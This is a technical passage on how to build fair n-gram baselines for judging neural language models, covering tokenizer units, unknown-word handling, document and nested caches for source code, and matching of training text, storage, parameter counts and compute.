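This method converts token probabilities to byte probabilities. Converting from bytes to a different set of tokens is much harder. *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) estimates that this requires 30,000 to 250,000 probabilities for each token of the text, and errors in approximate byte probabilities accumulate. Bytes are therefore the practical common unit for models with different tokenizers. *Perplexity gap analysis*, part of the documentation for Marin, an open project for training language models, describes a tool that assigns each token's loss to the bytes it covers, so researchers can compare two models on the same part of a document and see where their losses differ.

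### How much text a 5-gram model uses

A 5-gram model uses the four preceding tokens, whatever their length. The table shows how much text those tokens cover, assuming that a word and its space take six bytes. The last column gives the order needed to cover at least as much text as the word 5-gram. This is n = 1 + R/b, rounded up, where R is the desired reach in bytes and b is the number of bytes per token.

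| Token | Bytes per token | Average reach of a 5-gram | Order needed for 24 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 6 | 24 bytes | 5 |
| Long subword | 4.5 | 18 bytes | 7 |
| Short subword | 3.5 | 14 bytes | 8 |
| Character | 1 | 4 bytes | 25 |

A character 5-gram model's context often doesn't cover the whole previous word. The 5-gram model that scored 29% in Liu and colleagues' agreement test used subwords, so its context covered less text than a word 5-gram model's would have.

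The average reach can mislead because some stretches of text consist of short tokens. For example, the four tokens "(", "19", "98" and ")" cover only six characters. In *Effective Context in Transformers*, Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026) argue that the important measure is how much text a window almost always contains. Using several tokenizers on Wikipedia text, they found that windows of 128 tokens reliably contained about three to five times as many characters as tokens. Four-token windows probably vary more in relative terms, so a researcher should measure their reach directly on the test text.

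Even with the same reach, smaller units can give a higher loss. Fesharaki and colleagues illustrate this with a language of four letters, written as 00, 01, 10 and 11, in which each letter depends only on the one before. Suppose a model predicts the next bit from the context 101. If the last two bits form a letter, the next bit starts a new one. If the first two bits form a letter, the next bit completes the letter that the final 1 began. The right probabilities may differ between the two cases, but the model has to use the same ones for both. A model that predicts whole letters doesn't have this problem.

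They proved that this kind of splitting can never lower the best possible loss and can raise it even when the context contains all the relevant history. They checked the result with n-gram models on artificial sequences of 500,000 symbols, and the extra loss matched their formula. The problem is probably less serious in English, because a character model can usually tell where it is in a word once its context includes a space.

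To compare n-gram models fairly across units, a researcher can start with orders that give each model about the same amount of text as context, then raise each order until the loss on held-out text stops falling. *SuperBPE* also matches the amount of text for neural models by fixing the context length in bytes instead of tokens.

### Character n-gram models and compressors

*Who Needs Words?* (2019) compares word and character n-gram models on the *Wall Street Journal*. The word 4-gram model had a per-word perplexity of 156, and the character 10-gram model had one between 211 and 243. The character model's result is a range because it also gives probability to strings outside the word model's list. The higher figure counts this probability against the character model, while the lower one corrects for it using only the most likely words.

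The character model was therefore 0.44 to 0.64 bits per word worse. But it used only nine preceding characters, while three words and their spaces would take about 18, so part of the gap may come from its shorter context. The calculation also left out words missing from the word model's vocabulary, on which a character model should have an advantage.

Character n-gram models can be useful baselines for tasks that require predicting one character at a time. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) studies typing aids for people who cannot speak and uses a character 12-gram model trained on web text and film subtitles as its baseline. The 12-gram model takes 0.1 milliseconds per prediction, while a small subword network takes 79 milliseconds because a search has to convert its token probabilities into character probabilities.

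Entropy pruning cut the full 12-gram model from 5 billion parameters to 71 million. The model uses Witten-Bell smoothing, which tolerates pruning better than Kneser-Ney. The pruned version is a reasonable baseline for a typing aid that has to run on a small device, but the full version would be better for a claim about what the network has learned.

Text compressors are another source of character-level baselines. A compressor can store a text in almost exactly as many bits as the total negative log probability its model assigns to it, so the compressed size in bits divided by the original size in bytes gives bits per byte. *Nacrith* (2026) lists about 2.0 bits per byte on English text for Prediction by Partial Matching, a count method that uses contexts of different lengths. On a standard 100-million-byte file from Wikipedia, it lists 1.27 for PAQ8px, which blends hundreds of context models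 with small neural networks, and 1.17 for CMIX, which combines more than 2,000 context models with LSTMs.

The small difference between PAQ8px and CMIX can't be credited to the LSTMs alone, since CMIX also has far more context models. These figures also aren't fair baselines for a pretrained network, because the compressors start with no knowledge of English and learn from the file as they go. On a 152-kilobyte file, they need 1.73 and 1.63 bits per byte because they have little text to learn from. A network pretrained on billions of words has a large advantage there that has nothing to do with its architecture.

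### Unknown words

A word-level model has a fixed vocabulary, and new text almost always contains words outside it. Researchers commonly replace all of these words with the same unknown-word symbol and score it like any other token. This makes prediction easier, because the model only has to predict that some unknown word comes next. With an empty vocabulary, every word becomes the same symbol and the perplexity is 1.

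Chelba and colleagues' version of the Penn Treebank has a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which leaves out 5.8% of the words in the test text. If a model also had to identify each missing word from 100,000 equally likely candidates, it would need another 16.6 bits per missing word, or 0.96 bits averaged over all words. The 5-gram model's perplexity would then rise from 143 to about 280. Perplexities are still comparable between two models with the same vocabulary, because both models do the same simplified task. But neither can be fairly compared with a subword or byte model, which has to spell out every word. Dividing a word model's total bits by the number of bytes in the text doesn't fix this, because the model never predicted the missing words' spellings.

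The choice can also hurt the n-gram model. If one word in five is a new name, identifying the names in this way takes 3.3 bits per word on average. A subword model that predicts well which letters go together would need fewer. The unknown-word symbol also removes information from the context. If "Burkina" is missing from the vocabulary, an n-gram model loses the best clue that "Faso" comes next. A network with subword tokens can use that clue, and its advantage could then be mistaken for evidence of deeper learning. The problem is extreme in source code, where programmers constantly invent names.

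Languages that pack more grammar into each word have more unknown words. Botha (2014), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages*, gives the examples of the Turkish word "evinizdeymişim", which means "I was apparently at your house", and the German "Regenschirmherstellergewerkschaft", a trade union of umbrella manufacturers. A word-level count model treats these as unrelated to the words for "house" and "umbrella". Botha extended Teh's Pitman-Yor model, described in the section on smoothing, to build German compounds from their parts.

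No single unit is best for every language. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) compares neural models trained on the New Testament by their perplexity per character. In English, splitting words into likely units of meaning with Morfessor gave 2.40, compared with 2.56 for characters and 2.59 for BPE with a vocabulary of 5,000. In one Yupik language, characters were best at 2.64, and the same kind of BPE was worst at 3.23. These results come from neural models, but they are a good reason to try several units for an n-gram baseline too. A byte-level BPE tokenizer includes every byte, so it can represent any text without an unknown-word symbol.

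### Sentence boundaries and text normalization

N-gram models often treat each sentence separately, while neural models usually keep context from earlier sentences. When Chelba and colleagues reset their LSTM at the start of each sentence, its perplexity rose from 84 to 95, so 0.18 bits of its 0.77-bit advantage over the 5-gram model came from earlier sentences. A researcher can remove this difference by resetting the neural model too, or by training the n-gram model on continuous text. Training on continuous text will probably help a 5-gram model only a little, since it uses at most the four previous tokens.

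End-of-sentence markers also affect the average. Suppose a model uses 7 bits for each of the 20 words in a sentence and 3 bits for the marker. The same model has a perplexity of 112 if the researcher counts the marker as a token, 128 if the researcher leaves it out, and 142 if the researcher includes its bits but divides by 20 words. For bits per byte, a simple solution is to treat the marker as the line break it replaces and count both its bits and its byte.

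Text normalization simplifies the text before scoring, for example by converting it to lower case or replacing every number with one symbol. Like an unknown-word symbol, this deletes information that the model would otherwise have to predict, such as the year when "in 1987" becomes "in N". Dividing the loss on the normalized text by the length of the original therefore gives a figure that is too low. The n-gram model and the network should either both predict the original text or both predict the same normalized version.

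## Letting the baseline learn from the document it is predicting

Unlike most neural networks, an ordinary n-gram model uses only the last few tokens of a document to predict the next one. A researcher can let it use earlier text by adding a cache, a second count model built from the document during the test. The idea dates to Kuhn's work in 1988 and relies on people being likely to reuse a word they have already used.

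### Counting the text read so far

The model mixes the cache with the ordinary n-gram model, which stays static:

p(w | h) = λ · p_static(w | h) + (1 − λ) · p_cache(w | h)

*Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) gives this as the basic form of the cache that Tu and colleagues used for source code in 2014. The weight λ can be constant or depend on how often the context h has appeared in the cache.

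Suppose a news story is about a Ms Vanterpool, and the static model gives this surname a probability of one in a million wherever it appears. After 300 words, the name has occurred four times, always after "Ms", which has occurred five times. A unigram cache, which ignores context, gives the name a probability of 4/300, while a bigram cache gives it 4/5 after "Ms". The table shows the loss on the next "Vanterpool" after "Ms" with λ = 0.9.

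| Model | Probability of the name | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Static model only | 0.000001 | 19.9 bits |
| With unigram cache | 0.0013 | 9.6 bits |
| With bigram cache | 0.08 | 3.6 bits |

The cache also adds 0.15 bits to the loss on any word it gives no probability, because that word keeps only 90% of its static probability. With the bigram cache, the improvement on one repeated name offsets this increase on about a hundred other words. The cache can't help with the first occurrence of the name, which has a slightly higher loss than it would without one.

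In Goodman's experiments on business news, a trigram cache improved the model almost twice as much as a unigram cache. This may be because a unigram cache makes a name that has appeared in the document more likely everywhere, while a trigram cache makes it more likely mainly after the words that preceded it earlier.

Caches tend to lower perplexity considerably but reduce speech recognition errors much less. One likely reason is that a perplexity test fills the cache with the correct text, whereas a speech recognizer has to fill it with its own output, mistakes included.

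Goodman also combined caching with Kneser-Ney smoothing, higher orders, skipping, word clusters and separate models for different types of sentence. Compared with a Katz trigram model, the best combinations reduced perplexity by up to 50% (1 bit per word) with 100,000 words of training data and by 41% (0.76 bits per word) with 284 million. A network that beats a Katz trigram model by three quarters of a bit per word may therefore be no better than the best count models.

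### Nested caches for source code

Caches matter especially for source code, because the names programmers invent tend to recur within a file or folder. Dam, Tran and Pham (2016), in *A deep language model for software code*, proposed using an LSTM to predict code. Hellendoorn and Devanbu (2017), in *Are Deep Neural Networks the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code?*, argued that a carefully adapted n-gram model could do better.

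Their corpus contained 1.6 billion tokens from 14,317 Java projects on GitHub. Each token was a whole name, keyword or symbol. The networks could not handle this much data, so the main comparison used about 1% of it, with 16 million tokens from 107 projects for training and 5.3 million tokens from 38 other projects for testing. The larger LSTM still took about three days to train on a graphics processor, while the n-gram model took about 15 seconds on an ordinary processor.

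Hellendoorn and Devanbu's nested cache keeps separate counts for the current file, each folder that contains it, and the training corpus. For a given context, the model starts with the estimate from the training corpus. It averages this with the outermost folder's estimate, averages the result with the next folder's estimate, and continues inward to the file. It skips any level that has no count for the context. If three levels have counts, the most local one gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each.

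In their example, a programmer working on a billing file has typed "customer." and wants a suggestion. In that file, "bill" has followed 99% of the time. In neighbouring folders, "ship" has followed 60% of the time and "bill" 39%. If the training corpus doesn't contain this context, the model averages the figures from the file and the folders, which gives 69% for "bill" and 30% for "ship". It then blends these averages with estimates from shorter contexts.

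The underlying n-gram model had order 6 and used Jelinek-Mercer smoothing with a weight of one half for every context. This crude method beat modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, the reverse of Chen and Goodman's result for English. A Kneser-Ney trigram model, the usual baseline in earlier work on code, was 0.56 bits per token worse. Hellendoorn and Devanbu suspect that Kneser-Ney smoothing relies too much on short contexts for code, where long ones are more informative. Copied files may also have contributed, because they make long matches more reliable and distort the counts that determine the Kneser-Ney discounts.

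They compared the models in three settings. In the static setting, the trained model doesn't change, although a file cache still fills up as the model reads each file. In the dynamic setting, models also learn from each part of the test text after predicting it. The n-gram model adds the new counts, and the network takes a single training step on each new sample. In the maintenance setting, the model can use all other files in the project, as it could when a programmer edits existing software. The table gives the loss in bits per token.

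| Model | Static | Dynamic | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gram | 3.94 | 2.64 | 2.32 |
| 6-gram with file cache | 2.45 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| 6-gram with nested cache | – | 1.70 | 1.41 |
| LSTM, one layer of 300 units | 3.22 | 1.84 | – |
| LSTM, two layers of 650 units | 3.03 | 1.91 | – |

In the static setting, the larger LSTM is 0.91 bits better than the n-gram model without a cache and 0.58 bits worse than the one with a file cache. In the dynamic setting, the nested cache is only 0.14 bits better than the best LSTM. The lowest figure, 1.41, has no neural counterpart, because Hellendoorn and Devanbu considered it infeasible to train the networks separately for each file.

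The larger LSTM also gained less from the test files than the smaller one, possibly because it needs several passes over new text to adjust its many parameters. A cache can make a new name likely after one occurrence, but one small training step may barely change a network's prediction.

#### The effect of a fixed vocabulary

These results depend heavily on how the models treat unknown words. To make the networks trainable, Hellendoorn and Devanbu replaced every token that appeared fewer than five times in the training data with a single unknown-word symbol. This left a vocabulary of about 74,000 tokens and made prediction easier, as the previous section explained.

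Removing the vocabulary limit raised the nested cache's loss from 1.70 to 2.57 bits in the dynamic setting and from 1.41 to 2.23 in the maintenance setting. Hellendoorn and Devanbu call the improvement from a limited vocabulary misleading. With an unlimited vocabulary, nearby files were still useful. In the maintenance setting, nested folder counts without a file cache scored 2.94 bits, compared with 3.32 for a file cache without nested counts.

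The LSTMs could not produce names outside their vocabulary, so Hellendoorn and Devanbu assigned them 17.63 bits for each such name, equivalent to a random guess among about 200,000 tokens. On the first million test tokens, the dynamic LSTM scored 3.93 bits and the nested cache 1.92. The LSTM was about 0.23 bits better on tokens in its vocabulary, so its entire deficit came from the names outside it. The nested cache averaged only 0.72 bits on those names, presumably because most of them had already appeared nearby.

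This is strong evidence that a fixed vocabulary works badly for code, but much weaker evidence against neural networks. A network that could build new names from smaller units, such as characters, might keep its advantage on familiar tokens and lose much less on unfamiliar ones.

### A network that can spell new names

Karampatsis and Sutton (2019), in *Maybe Deep Neural Networks are the Best Choice for Modeling Source Code*, built such a network. They split names into subwords with byte-pair encoding, so the network could assemble any name from pieces. This matters especially for code. They report that in an English corpus of about a billion words, 0.32% of test words are outside the vocabulary, compared with more than 13% for a Java corpus of similar size.

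Their network was a GRU, a close relative of the LSTM. They used the same test projects as Hellendoorn and Devanbu and copied the n-gram results from the 2017 paper. To make the two kinds of model comparable, they multiplied the probabilities of each token's subwords and computed the loss per full token. The network also learned during the test, taking one training step on each sequence after predicting it. The table gives the loss in bits per token, and the subword rows are for 5,000 merges.

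| Model | Training tokens | Static | Dynamic | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-gram with nested cache | 16 million | – | 2.57 | 2.23 |
| Network, fixed vocabulary | 16 million | 4.30 | 3.07 | – |
| Network, subwords | 16 million | 4.78 | 2.27 | 1.51 |
| 6-gram with nested cache | 1.4 billion | – | 2.49 | 2.17 |
| Network, subwords | 1.4 billion | 3.35 | 1.72 | 1.06 |

With equal training data, the subword network beats the nested cache by 0.30 bits in the dynamic setting and 0.72 in the maintenance setting. The 0.30-bit lead is not robust, because a version of the network with 10,000 merges scored 2.54 bits, almost the same as the n-gram model.

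Subwords alone don't explain the result. In the static setting, the fixed-vocabulary network had a lower loss than the subword network, contrary to the paper's general conclusion that the subword network predicts much better. The paper doesn't specify how unknown names counted toward the fixed-vocabulary network's loss, so that loss may be too low. The subword network became clearly better once both networks could learn from the test project. Karampatsis and Sutton suggest that only a subword network can learn patterns about the project's new names this way.

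Learning from the test project reduced the subword network's loss from 4.78 to 2.27 bits, while about ninety times as much training data reduced it only to 3.35. The comparison between counting models and neural networks therefore depends largely on which model can learn from the project, and how well.

#### Why more data helped the n-gram model so little

Karampatsis and Sutton report that n-gram models can't improve with larger training sets, while neural models can. But in their dynamic setting, the nested cache did improve slightly, from 2.57 to 2.49 bits. The subword network gained 0.55 bits. Hellendoorn and Devanbu had also found a small gain, 0.06 bits, from the full corpus.

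One plausible reason is that counts from other projects can't predict names that exist only in the test project. A subword network can learn from those projects how programmers put names together, and apply that to names it has never seen.

The n-gram model's blending rule probably limits its gain too. When a context has already occurred in both the file and one of its folders, the training corpus gets a quarter of the weight, however large it is. The smoothing weight stays at one half even for frequent contexts. A model with weights fitted on validation text might have gained more. The large-corpus comparison also leaves out the plain n-gram model, so it doesn't show how much n-gram models without a cache gain from more data.

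Both papers changed several things besides the model type. Hellendoorn and Devanbu gave their n-gram model an unlimited vocabulary and information about the project's folders, and compared it with networks that had neither. Karampatsis and Sutton used dropout and an extra hidden layer, which made even their fixed-vocabulary network much stronger than the 2017 one, but left the n-gram model unchanged. Neither paper compared the subword network with a tuned n-gram model that used subword tokens and a nested cache.

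### When only the n-gram model adapts

In *Modeling Vocabulary for Big Code Machine Learning*, Babii, Janes and Robbes (2019) worked on the same problem in parallel with Karampatsis and Sutton. They used the same collection of Java projects, with 10,106 for training and 2,165 for testing, but removed duplicate files, which made up 25% of the corpus. They trained LSTMs on subwords but kept whole tokens for the n-gram model, and converted the LSTMs' loss to bits per full token.

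| Model | Learns from test files after predicting them | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 6-gram with cache | No | 5.33 |
| LSTMs, up to 3 passes over the training data | No | 3.59–4.22 |
| LSTMs, 8 passes | No | 3.32–3.67 |
| n-gram without cache | Yes | 3.69 |
| n-gram with cache | Yes | 2.86 |

The n-gram model that scored 2.86 bits beat every LSTM in the study by at least 0.46 bits, but it learned from the test projects and the LSTMs did not, because Babii and colleagues were mainly interested in networks that could later be adapted to other tasks. Their result is therefore compatible with Karampatsis and Sutton's, where the network also adapted and beat the n-gram model.

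Learning from the test projects improved the cached n-gram model by 2.47 bits per token. It improved Karampatsis and Sutton's subword network by 2.51 bits when the network was trained on the small corpus. The test sets differ, but both gains are far larger than the differences between n-gram and neural models in their dynamic comparison.

The static score of 5.33 is much worse than the 2.45 that Hellendoorn and Devanbu reported for a similar model in 2017. Babii and colleagues attribute the difference to the removal of duplicates and to the many test tokens missing from the training data. The 2.45 also came from a model with a fixed vocabulary, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

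Babii and colleagues also tried split tokens with the n-gram model. After they accounted for the extra tokens, its performance hardly changed, and raising its order to 7 or 8 helped little. This makes it less likely that subwords alone would have made the n-gram model competitive in the other comparison.

### Caches inside neural models

Neural models can have caches too, and researchers added them because recurrent networks don't always make good use of earlier text. *Learning Python Code Suggestion with a Sparse Pointer Network* (2016) found that standard networks were poor at reusing names introduced many tokens earlier. Adding a component that can point back to those names and copy them raised accuracy by 5 percentage points over an LSTM.

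Babii and colleagues tested a neural cache, which stores the network's recent internal states together with the word that followed each one, and found that it helped only slightly. They think this is because such caches mainly help with unknown words, which a subword network can already produce.

*Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) describes a simpler cache for a subword network. The cache stores each name with the five tokens before it. When the same five tokens recur, the program retrieves the names that followed them, scores those names with the network, and gives the result a weight of 0.3 in the final ranking. This resembles a 6-gram cache, except that the probabilities come from the network.

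Neural models have since become the standard for code, and transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks. Cached n-gram models remain useful as baselines that need little compute. *Automated Variable Renaming* (2022) includes one because it performs well and takes a fraction of the compute to train, but acknowledges that neural models can beat it. Current transformers can take many files of a project as context, which gives them much of the information that the nested cache was designed to provide.

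### When a cache belongs in the baseline

An n-gram baseline should generally have access to the same test text as the network. If the network starts afresh with every sentence, the baseline needs no cache, but if the network reads a whole document, the baseline should have a cache that covers the document. If the network has other project files in its context or trains on them during the test, the baseline should count the n-grams in those files too. Otherwise, part of the gap between the two models comes from text that only the network could use.

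To keep the test fair, a researcher should add each token to the cache only after the model has predicted it, and clear the cache wherever the network's context ends. In the maintenance setting, other files in the project often use names defined in the file being predicted, so even the first use of a name in that file may be a repetition. Results from this setting apply to editing existing software and are weak evidence about writing a new project.

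The cache's weight needs tuning on validation text, because how much a cache helps depends on the material. Goodman found clear gains on news, but Karampatsis and Sutton report that Tu and colleagues' cache lowered the loss only for code, not for English.

A static n-gram model is a better baseline than one with a cache when the claim is that a network has learned to reuse earlier text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network has learned to pick up a new name after one mention. A cache can do this because its builder programmed it to, whereas the network had to learn it from data, so the network may have learned this ability even if it only matches the cache. The baseline should include a cache when the claim is that a network has learned grammar or the meaning of a program, because repetition could be a simpler explanation for the network's lower loss.

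It is often best to report both baselines. If Hellendoorn and Devanbu had published only one of their two static n-gram results, readers would have seen either a clear win or a clear loss for the LSTM. It also helps to report the loss separately for tokens that have already occurred in the document and those that have not. A cache can do little to predict new tokens, so a network's advantage on them must come from something other than repeating earlier tokens.

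## Matching training text, storage and parameter counts

A cache gives the n-gram model the same test text as the network, but the two models can still differ in training text, size and the work that went into building them. A researcher can try to match six things, each to answer a different question.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What usually stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Which model gets more out of this text? | Storage, computation |
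| Number of tokens | Which model gets more out of this amount of text? | Content of the text |
| Domain | Which model predicts better when both know this kind of text? | Amount of text |
| Bytes on disk | Which model predicts better in this much memory? | Training text |
| Parameters | Which design needs fewer stored numbers? | Storage per number, computation |
| Computation | Which model predicts better for this much computing? | Training text, size |

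Matching training text usually conflicts with matching storage or parameter counts, because an n-gram model grows with its corpus, whereas the builder of a network chooses its size. If both models get twice as much text, the n-gram index doubles in size and the network can stay the same size. To shrink the index to the network's size, a researcher has to discard text or n-grams. Computation is even harder to match, since counting n-grams in a corpus takes far less work than training a network on it.

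### Why the training text comes first

If an n-gram model and a neural network are trained on different text, the gap in loss reflects differences in both method and data, and the two scores alone can't separate them. The effect of the data can be large. In the German experiments from the section on suffix arrays, models trained on news predicted news 0.92 bits per word better than models trained on web text. That difference is larger than the LSTM's advantage over the 5-gram model on the Penn Treebank.

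Liu and colleagues measured the effects of size and domain separately. They mixed their ∞-gram model with Llama-2 networks and recorded how much this lowered perplexity compared with the network alone. They then repeatedly halved the text used for the counts, down to 1/256 of the Pile. Each doubling of the text increased the improvement by roughly the same amount, except on descriptions of medical research grants, where the smallest samples didn't help at all.

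In the other test, they counted only the part of the Pile from the same domain as the test text. This worked about as well as counting all of it, so nearly all of the improvement came from in-domain text. Two corpora with the same number of tokens can therefore produce baselines of very different strength. These results concern mixtures and don't give the loss of a count model on its own, but text that adds nothing to a mixture would probably not help the count model much either.

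Liu and colleagues' main results also suggest that a network's own training text affects how much it gains from ∞-gram counts. GPT-2 with 1.6 billion parameters and GPT-Neo with 125 million use the same tokenizer and have similar perplexities on the Pile's test set, 14.6 and 14.1, but only GPT-Neo was trained on the Pile. Adding ∞-gram counts from the Pile improved GPT-2 by 0.56 bits per token and GPT-Neo by 0.38. The networks also differ in size, but part of GPT-2's improvement probably came from the counts making up for its lack of training on the Pile.

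Mismatched training text also complicates studies that compare predictions instead of losses. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares a 5-gram model built from Wikipedia with Pythia, a family of open networks trained on the Pile. The correlation between their scores fell from 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter network to 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. Larger networks may rely less on 5-gram statistics, or they may have learned more from the parts of the Pile that don't resemble Wikipedia. Removing duplicates from the Pile also lowered the correlation, so a change in the training text alone can affect it.

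When the network's training corpus isn't public, as with GPT-2 and Llama-2, the researcher can choose text that favours the n-gram baseline, such as a larger corpus or one closer to the test set. If the network still wins, a shortage of data for the n-gram model can't be the reason. A win for the n-gram model is only weak evidence that it is better, because the choice of text favoured it.

### Counting the network's own corpus

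Open corpora and suffix-array indexes now make it practical to match training text exactly. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) counted n-grams in each network's training corpus, which was the Pile for Pythia and OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for the others. They counted whole words because the networks had different tokenizers. They used Stupid Backoff, whose unnormalized scores matter less here because they calculated correlations rather than perplexities.

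In a study of over 1,400 saved versions of networks at different stages of training, the networks' predictions correlated first with single-word frequencies, then with bigrams, and then with longer n-grams. Larger networks moved further away from the low-order statistics. Since the counts came from the networks' own training corpus, this makes it more likely that some of the decline in the Wikipedia study was a real effect of network size.

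*Shades of Zero* (2025) studies whether language models can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones. It uses an ∞-gram baseline built from Dolma v1.7, the same corpus used to train OLMo, one of the networks it tests.

A network and an n-gram model can draw on the same corpus but use different amounts of its text. Michaelov and colleagues trained some of their networks on about 524,000 tokens per step, or 52 million tokens after 100 steps, while the n-gram counts covered all of OpenWebText. *Shades of Zero* includes a version of OLMo trained on only 2 billion tokens of Dolma. Full counts suit a test of whether a network approaches the statistics of its corpus. To compare loss, however, the researcher should count only the documents the network has already been trained on, because full counts would give the n-gram model additional text.

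### Repeated passes over the same text

Neural networks often train on the same corpus several times. The recurrent networks in the One Billion Word Benchmark made ten passes, and Babii and colleagues' LSTMs made up to eight. Each training step changes the parameters only slightly, so a network may not learn all it can from the text in one pass.

A second pass over the training text does not improve an n-gram model. In the earlier example, it turns the counts after "visited" from 5, 3, 1 and 1 into 10, 6, 2 and 2, which leaves the ratios unchanged but makes the smoothing worse. With a discount of 0.75, the probability left for other words falls from 0.30 to 0.15, although the second pass adds no evidence that they are unlikely. If the builder calculates the discount from the doubled counts, it falls to zero, as it does after a count cutoff, because no n-gram occurs exactly once. The model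 then uses raw ratios again, and its perplexity is infinite.

An n-gram baseline should count each document once, even if the neural model trains on it several times. Both models are then trained on the same text, and the neural model's extra passes are a difference in computation.

This makes "the same number of tokens" ambiguous. The Pythia networks each trained on about 300 billion tokens. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) notes that this is just under one pass over the original Pile but about 1.5 passes over the deduplicated version, which has 207 billion tokens. For a network trained on the deduplicated version, the matching count model is therefore built from 207 billion tokens, not 300 billion.

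Repeating only some documents changes the ratios between n-gram counts. If a network trained on an encyclopedia three times and everything else once, the encyclopedia's phrases had extra weight. A researcher can match this weighting in the n-gram model by multiplying the encyclopedia's counts by three, provided the discounts come from the original counts or from tuning on held-out text.

### What a parameter is in a count model

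In a neural network, a parameter is a number that training adjusts. The parameters of an n-gram model are the numbers it stores, almost all of which are calculated directly from the counts. The table gives the totals that Chelba and colleagues list for the One Billion Word Benchmark. The last column is the number of hours multiplied by the number of processors.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Hours | Processors | Perplexity | Processor-hours |
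|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stupid Backoff 5-gram | 1.13 | 0.4 | 200 | 87.9 | 80 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 1.76 | 3 | 100 | 67.6 | 300 |
| Maximum entropy 4-gram | 6 | 3 | 1 | 101.3 | 3 |
| Recurrent, 256 units, with 9-gram features | 20 | 60 | 24 | 58.3 | 1,440 |
| Recurrent, 512 units, with 9-gram features | 20 | 120 | 24 | 54.5 | 2,880 |
| Recurrent, 1,024 units, with 9-gram features | 20 | 240 | 24 | 51.3 | 5,760 |

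Stupid Backoff needs one number for each of its 1.1 billion n-grams. The Kneser-Ney model has about 0.6 billion more, for a total of 1.76 billion. The extra numbers are presumably the factors α(h) for contexts that it may have to back off from. A researcher could also defensibly count only the values that someone has to choose or tune. For modified Kneser-Ney smoothing these are the discounts, three per order, so a 5-gram model would have 15 parameters.

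The recurrent models' figure of 20 billion parameters is just as hard to interpret. It is the same whether the network has 256 units or 1,024, so nearly all of these parameters must belong to the n-gram features. Those features come from a maximum entropy model, which learns a weight for each n-gram instead of calculating a probability from its count. Most of the extra size is therefore n-gram statistics, and a reader who saw only the totals could wrongly attribute the recurrent network's win to its being eleven times as large. The 4-gram maximum entropy model has more than three times as many parameters as the Kneser-Ney model but a much higher perplexity.

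Parameter count can't explain why two later networks beat the Kneser-Ney model on the same benchmark. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016) reports a perplexity of 30.6 for an LSTM with 1.8 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as the Kneser-Ney model has. With the same training text, the LSTM is better by 1.14 bits per word. In *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), a recurrent network beats the Kneser-Ney model with only 2% as many parameters.

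Even so, models with equal parameter counts can differ greatly in how many parameters they use for each prediction. To predict one word, a 5-gram model with 1.76 billion numbers looks up only a handful of them. A neural network without such a table typically uses a large share of its parameters for each prediction, which is one reason it can do more with fewer.

Two neural models can be matched more closely than a neural model and a table of counts, which has no number of training steps to match. Das and colleagues gave their new model, the tree-gram, the same parameter count, context length and number of training steps as each transformer they compared it with. Tree-grams did better than shallow transformers up to an n of about 8, and deep transformers did better with longer contexts. Das and colleagues caution that the remaining gap could come from poorer training methods for tree-grams,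 which this matching did not equalize.

### The storage calculation

The infini-gram index takes 7 bytes per token, and a network's parameters usually take 2 bytes each. For a corpus of N tokens and a network with P parameters, the ratio of their sizes is

7N / 2P = 3.5 · N/P

The index needs about 9.8 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens, 70 times the 140 gigabytes needed for a network with 70 billion parameters. The index takes only 7 gigabytes for 1 billion tokens, the same as a network with 3.5 billion parameters.

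The network and the index can match in both training text and storage only if the network has 3.5 parameters for every training token. The 70-billion-parameter network in this example has one parameter for every 20 tokens. To fit the index into 140 gigabytes, a researcher would have to cut the corpus to 20 billion tokens, about 1.4% of the original, which is a little more than six halvings. Liu and colleagues' ablation tested eight halvings, and nearly every one reduced how much the counts could contribute.

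The size of a count model also depends on its file format. The plain 5-gram table that Liu and colleagues put at 28 terabytes would be nearly three times as large as the index. If a token averages four bytes, the compressed index of *Infini-gram mini* would take about 2.5 terabytes, or 18 times the size of the network. All three formats can supply 5-gram counts, so a claim that a network is 70 times smaller than an n-gram model depends partly on which format is used.

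Matching models by storage makes the most sense when memory is the actual limit. Baltescu and Blunsom (2014), in *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation*, compared 5-gram models with neural models that used the same four preceding words. The full n-gram model, built from 2 billion words of English, took 12 gigabytes, and the standard neural model took 0.4 gigabytes. In French-to-English translation, the n-gram model scored 33.0 BLEU and the neural model 31.6. When they limited both to less than 1 gigabyte, the neural models scored more than one BLEU point higher.

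However, Baltescu and Blunsom made their n-gram models smaller by training them on random samples of the sentences. A model under 1 gigabyte was therefore trained on at most about a twelfth of the text, while the neural models were trained on all of it. Pruning a model built from the full corpus might have done much less harm. In the voice search experiments described in the section on order and pruning, cutting a Katz 5-gram model to an eighth of its n-grams raised perplexity only slightly. The comparison shows that neural models were a good choice for small devices, but it probably overstates their advantage over the best small n-gram model.

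The ranking also depended on the measure. The neural model had the lower perplexity, 115 against 120, with a thirtieth of the memory, but it produced worse translations. Judged by loss alone, it would have ranked first even without matching storage.

### Computation

The largest recurrent model in the benchmark used about 19 times as many processor-hours as the Kneser-Ney model. Chelba and colleagues warn that these times may not be comparable, because they depend on the software. The n-gram models ran across many machines and may have spent much of their time on communication, so the true difference could be larger.

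The usual estimate for training a transformer is 6PD arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it processes. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this is about 6 × 10²³. Indexing the same text took Liu and colleagues about 6,100 processor-hours. A decade earlier, the largest recurrent model took a similar number of processor-hours to train on less than a billion words, on older hardware.

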